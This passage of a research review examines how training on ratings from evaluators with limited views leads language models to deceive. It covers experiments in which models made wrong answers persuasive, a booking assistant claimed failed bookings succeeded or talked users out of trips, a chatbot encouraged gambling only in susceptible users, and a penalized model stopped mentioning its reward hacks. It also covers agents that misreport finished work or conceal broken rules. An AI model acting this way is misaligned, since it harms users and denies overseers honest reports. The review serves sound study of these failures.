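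The developers don't need to know her actual features either. Lang and Forré prove that another set of features can replace them if it can represent every combination of true return and ratings that hers can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest using the internal activations of a large AI model. The developers would fit a linear function that predicts her ratings from the model's activations when the model is given what she saw, then apply the same function to its activations when it is given the full run.

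If the evaluator lacks information that the model would need too, the only change this requires to ordinary RLHF is to show the reward model only what the evaluator saw while it learns from her ratings. This is harder when the model understands the evidence better than she does, because its activations must then reflect her mistakes. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and haven't tested it. A prompt might well change what a model writes without changing how its activations represent the truth.

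### Penalties for deception

Li and colleagues argue that methods based on a list of possible beliefs don't carry over to agents that act and write in free-form language. They propose adding a monitor that reads the entire run, including what the evaluator didn't see, and writes a critique of any deception it finds. A verifier gives the critique a score of +c if it correctly exposes deception, 0 if it correctly reports none, and −c otherwise. The monitor's reward is this score, and the assistant's reward is its rating minus λ times the score.

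They prove that with a perfect verifier, the monitor reports honestly and the assistant doesn't deceive in any equilibrium, as long as some truly optimal policy is honest and the penalty is large enough. For every deceptive policy, the expected penalty must exceed the extra overestimation that the policy gains over the honest optimum, with any underestimation counting as negative. In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, r = 1 and p_H at 50%, suppressing errors gains 1.5. If the monitor flags only hidden failures, which occur in half the runs, the condition is

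½ × λc > 1.5

or a penalty above 3 for each hidden failure. The condition is stricter than necessary here. Suppressing errors looks only 1 point better than logging everything, so a penalty above 2 already removes the incentive.

The verifier can make mistakes, provided its average score for any critique is off by less than c/2. A correct critique still scores higher on average than an incorrect one, so the monitor gains nothing by inventing deception or overlooking it. The penalty must also be large enough to deter deception despite these errors.

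The approach depends on a monitor that can see and understand everything the assistant did, which assumes that much of the original problem is already solved. It also addresses only deception. In the NumPy example, an assistant that floods a doubtful evaluator with verbose output isn't deceiving her, so it isn't penalized. The verbose installation still looks best to her, and the assistant keeps producing logs she doesn't want.

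## Experiments and reports on language models trained on feedback

Lang and colleagues' proofs describe the policy that scores best with an evaluator who sees only part of the work. Only experiments can show whether training leads a real language model to such a policy. The experiments illustrate the incentive but don't test the theorems, which are about optimal policies and hold regardless of how any particular model behaves.

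A model may fail to mention that something went wrong for at least three reasons. It may have made an error, such as misreading a log. Its training may have favored leaving failures out because evaluators gave higher ratings when it did. Or the omission may help the user, as when an assistant removes the unusable versions from a list. To tell these apart, we need to know whether the model had the information it left out, what its evaluators could see, and whether the user ended up better or worse off.

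### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment with human evaluators to test whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder to spot, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models. Llama-2-7B answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems.

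The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier study. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' outputs and choose the better one. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They meant this to imitate a hurried reviewer, since people in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

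Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students were then hired to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without being told which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
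|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. In the first row, the readers ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

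The figures in the last column could rise even if the model had improved. If training removed every obvious error and left the subtle ones, evaluators would accept a larger share of the errors that remained. Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. They also checked that a few gullible people weren't responsible, and found that between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors after RLHF. The evaluators hadn't stopped trying either, since the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

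The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence. In one case it made up economic statistics, which a reader cited as a reason to agree. The incorrect programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on the few tests they wrote themselves. One program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its layout was clear enough for students to find the error.

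### What the model and its judge could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment and found serious faults in its code. During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

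The model seems to have responded by guessing. In Chandna and colleagues' reruns, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model from the original study already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

A model that can't know the answer isn't withholding it when it argues for the wrong one. The question-answering results therefore show ordinary errors that training made more persuasive.

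Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version but gave both the model and its judge the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it write out its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the written reasoning also made some difference. They didn't repeat the trial with human evaluators or rerun the other question-answering version.

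*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team defending its design. The team argues that real supervisors don't have time to check long articles either, and that many companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories also cut their training texts short. The first point is a fair defense of using a judge who hasn't read the passage, which is the situation Lang and colleagues analyze, but it doesn't justify keeping the passage from the model. Neither the model nor the judge could see enough in the original experiment, and both could in the corrected one. Neither team tested an informed model with an uninformed judge, which is the case the theory is about.

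The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that students found hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect. In most cases the model received the full problem description, and its reward depended on two easy tests.

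It is still unclear whether the model's internal state distinguished its faulty programs from its sound ones. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. This kind of detector scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on another model that its developers had trained to write flawed code when triggered, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model. One possible reason is that nothing inside the RLHF model marked these programs as wrong. Training on two simple tests favors any program that passes them, so it can produce errors that reviewers miss even if the model could not have written a better program. That would still count as deceptive inflation, which doesn't depend on whether the model internally represents the errors.

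### A booking assistant that hides its errors

In another experiment, the model definitely had the information. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an assistant to help people book things such as flights. The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns an error, such as a server being down. The user can't see the tool's output and tends to give the assistant a bad rating if it mentions the error.

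The language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated the users and also served as the assistant. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, trained the assistant towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated ones, and used the updated assistant in the next round. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, even though new behavior arises only by random variation in this method and the starting model had already been through safety training.

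The assistant learned three ways of avoiding the bad rating. It told users that the booking had succeeded, acted as if it had never called the tool, or tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The error message was in the assistant's input and the habit grew with training, so misreading is an unlikely explanation. Omitting the error didn't help users either, since they had no ticket. This is the clearest example in these experiments of an omission that raises a rating.

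It is less clear how often this would happen outside the laboratory. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble, and the booking tool always failed, so the assistant could never earn a good rating by making a booking. The simulated error also came with an instruction not to suggest certain next steps, which left fewer honest ways to please the user. No real person gave any of the ratings. The researchers reply that repeatedly releasing such models to real users would be expensive and possibly unethical, and that the problem can arise even if only a few users reward bad behavior.

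"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" describes a chatbot trained on feedback from simulated users to give therapy-style advice. Most of these users rewarded good advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement of habits such as gambling or heavy drinking. The trained model learned to recognize those users from their background information and encouraged only them. An auditor reading 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing none with such a user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

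A limited view affects more users than gullibility does, because nobody using the booking assistant can see the tool's output. Training on ratings from paid evaluators may be safer in another respect, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it and so can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general.

The researchers saw similar behavior when they trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters and when they used a different training algorithm in early experiments, so the result probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one model. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about the experiment by Wen's team, but they accept that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people. Carroll worked on both that critique and the booking experiment.

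### Filters and self-justifications

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behavior by having a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but led it to talk users out of booking. The filter could detect a lie about the tool's output, but a remark about the weather that discouraged booking looked like ordinary conversation.

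Adding standard safety examples to the training data worked no better. The therapy chatbot remained about as harmful even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

The researchers gave a trained therapy chatbot a private space to write its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes after misreading the case to make the justification fit. The model had no such space during training, so training never rewarded this reasoning directly. A model can therefore describe an omission as kindness when training favored the omission for another reason. Its explanation is weak evidence that an omission was for the user's benefit, compared with a record of what happened to the user.

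### Letting evaluators see the outcome

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. A user who waits until she is at the airport to rate the booking assistant will know that she has no ticket. Waiting is slow, so *RLHS* shows evaluators a simulation of what happens next and then asks them to rate the conversation. In three simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people, users ended up significantly better off than with ordinary RLHF, and their satisfaction stayed high. There was also some evidence that the improvement carried over to other tasks.

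We can use the CUDA example from the proofs to estimate how much hindsight an evaluator needs. When the installation works half the time, a hidden failure is worth −5, a visible one −4, and a silent log looks worth −2 to an evaluator who is 50% sure that it hides a failure. Now suppose she discovers what lies behind a silent log in a fraction q of cases before giving her rating, and that she scores each run at what she thinks it is worth. A hidden failure then scores, on average,

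(1 − q) × (−2) + q × (−5) = −2 − 3q

This is lower than −4 once q is above ⅔, so the assistant would do better to log everything only if hindsight exposed more than two thirds of hidden failures. If the evaluator trusted every silent log, the threshold would be five sixths.

Much less hindsight is enough when the installation works only 10% of the time and the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. No amount of suspicion could fix this case, but with hindsight, stopping scores higher once q exceeds about 23% for this evaluator, or about 35% for one who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

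A simulated outcome has this effect only if it includes the hidden fact. If the simulation assumes the flight is booked because the assistant said so, it will predict a pleasant trip, and the evaluator will reward the lie with even more confidence. The method therefore works best when the simulator has information the evaluator lacks. *RLHS* also acknowledges that a single simulated outcome may be too crude for situations with many stages.

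Even feedback collected after the real outcome would not reveal one of the booking assistant's tricks, which is to talk the user out of the trip when the booking fails. A user who wrongly believes she has a ticket will eventually find out, but one who has been talked out of the trip stays at home and never learns that the booking failed. She may even be grateful for the advice. Someone would have to look at the tool's output to catch this.

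The corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues also tests showing the judge more, and it found a large effect. But they gave the passage to both the model and the judge, and having the passage makes the model's task easier whoever judges it. Wen and colleagues' training on actual correctness is a cleaner comparison because only the reward changed. However, correctness can be used as a reward only when someone already has the answers.

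### A penalty on written reasoning

The same kind of incentive appeared in a training run at Google. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly, was also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning.

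Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report on the model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

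Suppose the 26% rise in those features reflects an equal rise in hacks. For every 1,000 hacks at the start, the model mentioned 888 and left out 112. By the end there were 1,260, of which it mentioned about 801 and left out about 459. The number it left out roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only 10%. Since hacking words fell by 61%, the model probably also wrote less about the hacks it did mention. Anyone measuring hacking by counting those words would have thought it had more than halved.

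This closely resembles rating from a partial view, because the penalty depended on how the shortcut was described in the reasoning, while the shortcut itself was in the solution. Suppose a shortcut adds 2 points to the score and mentioning it subtracts 3. Compared with proper work, a shortcut the model mentions loses 1 point and one it doesn't mention gains 2. Training then favors the unmentioned shortcut, just as the evaluator who saw only a log favored the hidden failure.

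The accident also differs from the earlier examples in that no person was giving ratings and anyone could inspect the solution. The reasoning was useful because nobody had been training the model to make it look good. Penalizing the reasoning means grading it too, which makes it less reliable as evidence. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

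In a similar run in the report, where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. They are therefore unlikely to have fallen anyway as the model became more practiced. With only two runs, we can't tell how much the size of the effect would vary if Google repeated them.

The model's silence about its hacks could not have helped a user, who was left with a solution that was less likely to be sound, and it gave developers less warning. Simple error is also a poor explanation for the trend, because mentions of hacks didn't fall in the same way in the comparison run. But we can't tell from the figures whether the model had learned to conceal hacks or had merely stopped writing the kind of sentence that lost points.

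### False reports of finished work

The released model, Gemini 4 Argon, also tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, according to Dragan and Popa. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists such behavior under specification gaming, cheating and overreach. These categories are broader than misreporting, since a model can cheat openly, for instance by editing a test and saying so. A model can also do honest work and then describe it wrongly.

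The rate of false reports also depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks, fails 200 and reports 20 of those failures as successes. Its successor fails only 50 but reports 15 of them as successes. False reports have fallen from 2% to 1.5% of all tasks but risen from 10% to 30% of failures. The second figure is closer to what Lang and colleagues' theory is about, because it measures how often a model that has failed reports success. Measuring it requires checking the work independently of the model's own account.

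*Why do models task game* examines what several models, mainly DeepSeek v4 Pro, write in their reasoning just before they misrepresent their work. Often the reasoning shows no sign of a plan. In a typical case, the model writes only that it will now summarize what it has done, then gives a false summary. The study leaves open how much this reflects an intention to deceive and how much a habit that produces false summaries.

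It also reports that models that cheat more often on long tasks are more likely to make up answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. This suggests a general tendency to produce whatever looks like a good answer. Ratings could create that tendency, since an evaluator who can't check an answer will usually prefer a complete one to an admission of ignorance. But the correlation could have another cause, and the study suggests developers' priorities as one. Either way, a made-up answer about a nonexistent tool doesn't hide anything the model knew, so it resembles the persuasive guesses of the model that had never seen the passage.

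Some cases look much more deliberate. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent built from an official Google tutorial. When a tool returned something unexpected, the model's reasoning included a clear rule from its instructions and a safe way to comply, but the model broke the rule anyway. It then left this out of its answer to the user, which ignorance of the rule can't explain, and its reasoning discussed both the concealment and what evaluators could see. But this is an anecdote about one agent, so it can't show how often this happens or whether feedback training caused it.

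### Designs that can separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time and seeing whether the omission goes away. The rater and the user would have to be different people, so that researchers could show the rater more without changing what the user sees. The table gives the pattern to expect in a model retrained under each condition.

| Why the model omits a failure | The rater can also see the tool's output | The user needs to know about the failure | The error message is easier to notice |
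|---|---|---|---|
| It helps the user | Continues, if the rater judges by the user's interests | Stops | Continues |
| It raises the rating | Becomes rarer | Continues while the rater can't see the output | Continues |
| Plain error | Changes little at first | Continues | Becomes rarer |

The entry for plain error in the first column is the least certain. A rater who sees the tool's output will mark down careless mistakes as well as convenient ones, so further training should eventually reduce both. Researchers can check for carelessness more directly by asking the model afterwards what the tool returned, in a separate conversation that doesn't affect its score. If the model answers correctly but told the user something different, it didn't misread the output.

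The booking experiment meets part of this standard, because the model had the error message and the user plainly needed to know about it, but it has no version in which the rater could see the message. Google's two runs come closest to changing only what the penalty could affect, but they concern the model's reasoning, not its reports to a user. None of these experiments includes a case where leaving something out would help the user. A model trained only on tasks where omission does harm could learn to report every detail and would then do badly with the user who needs a shorter list.
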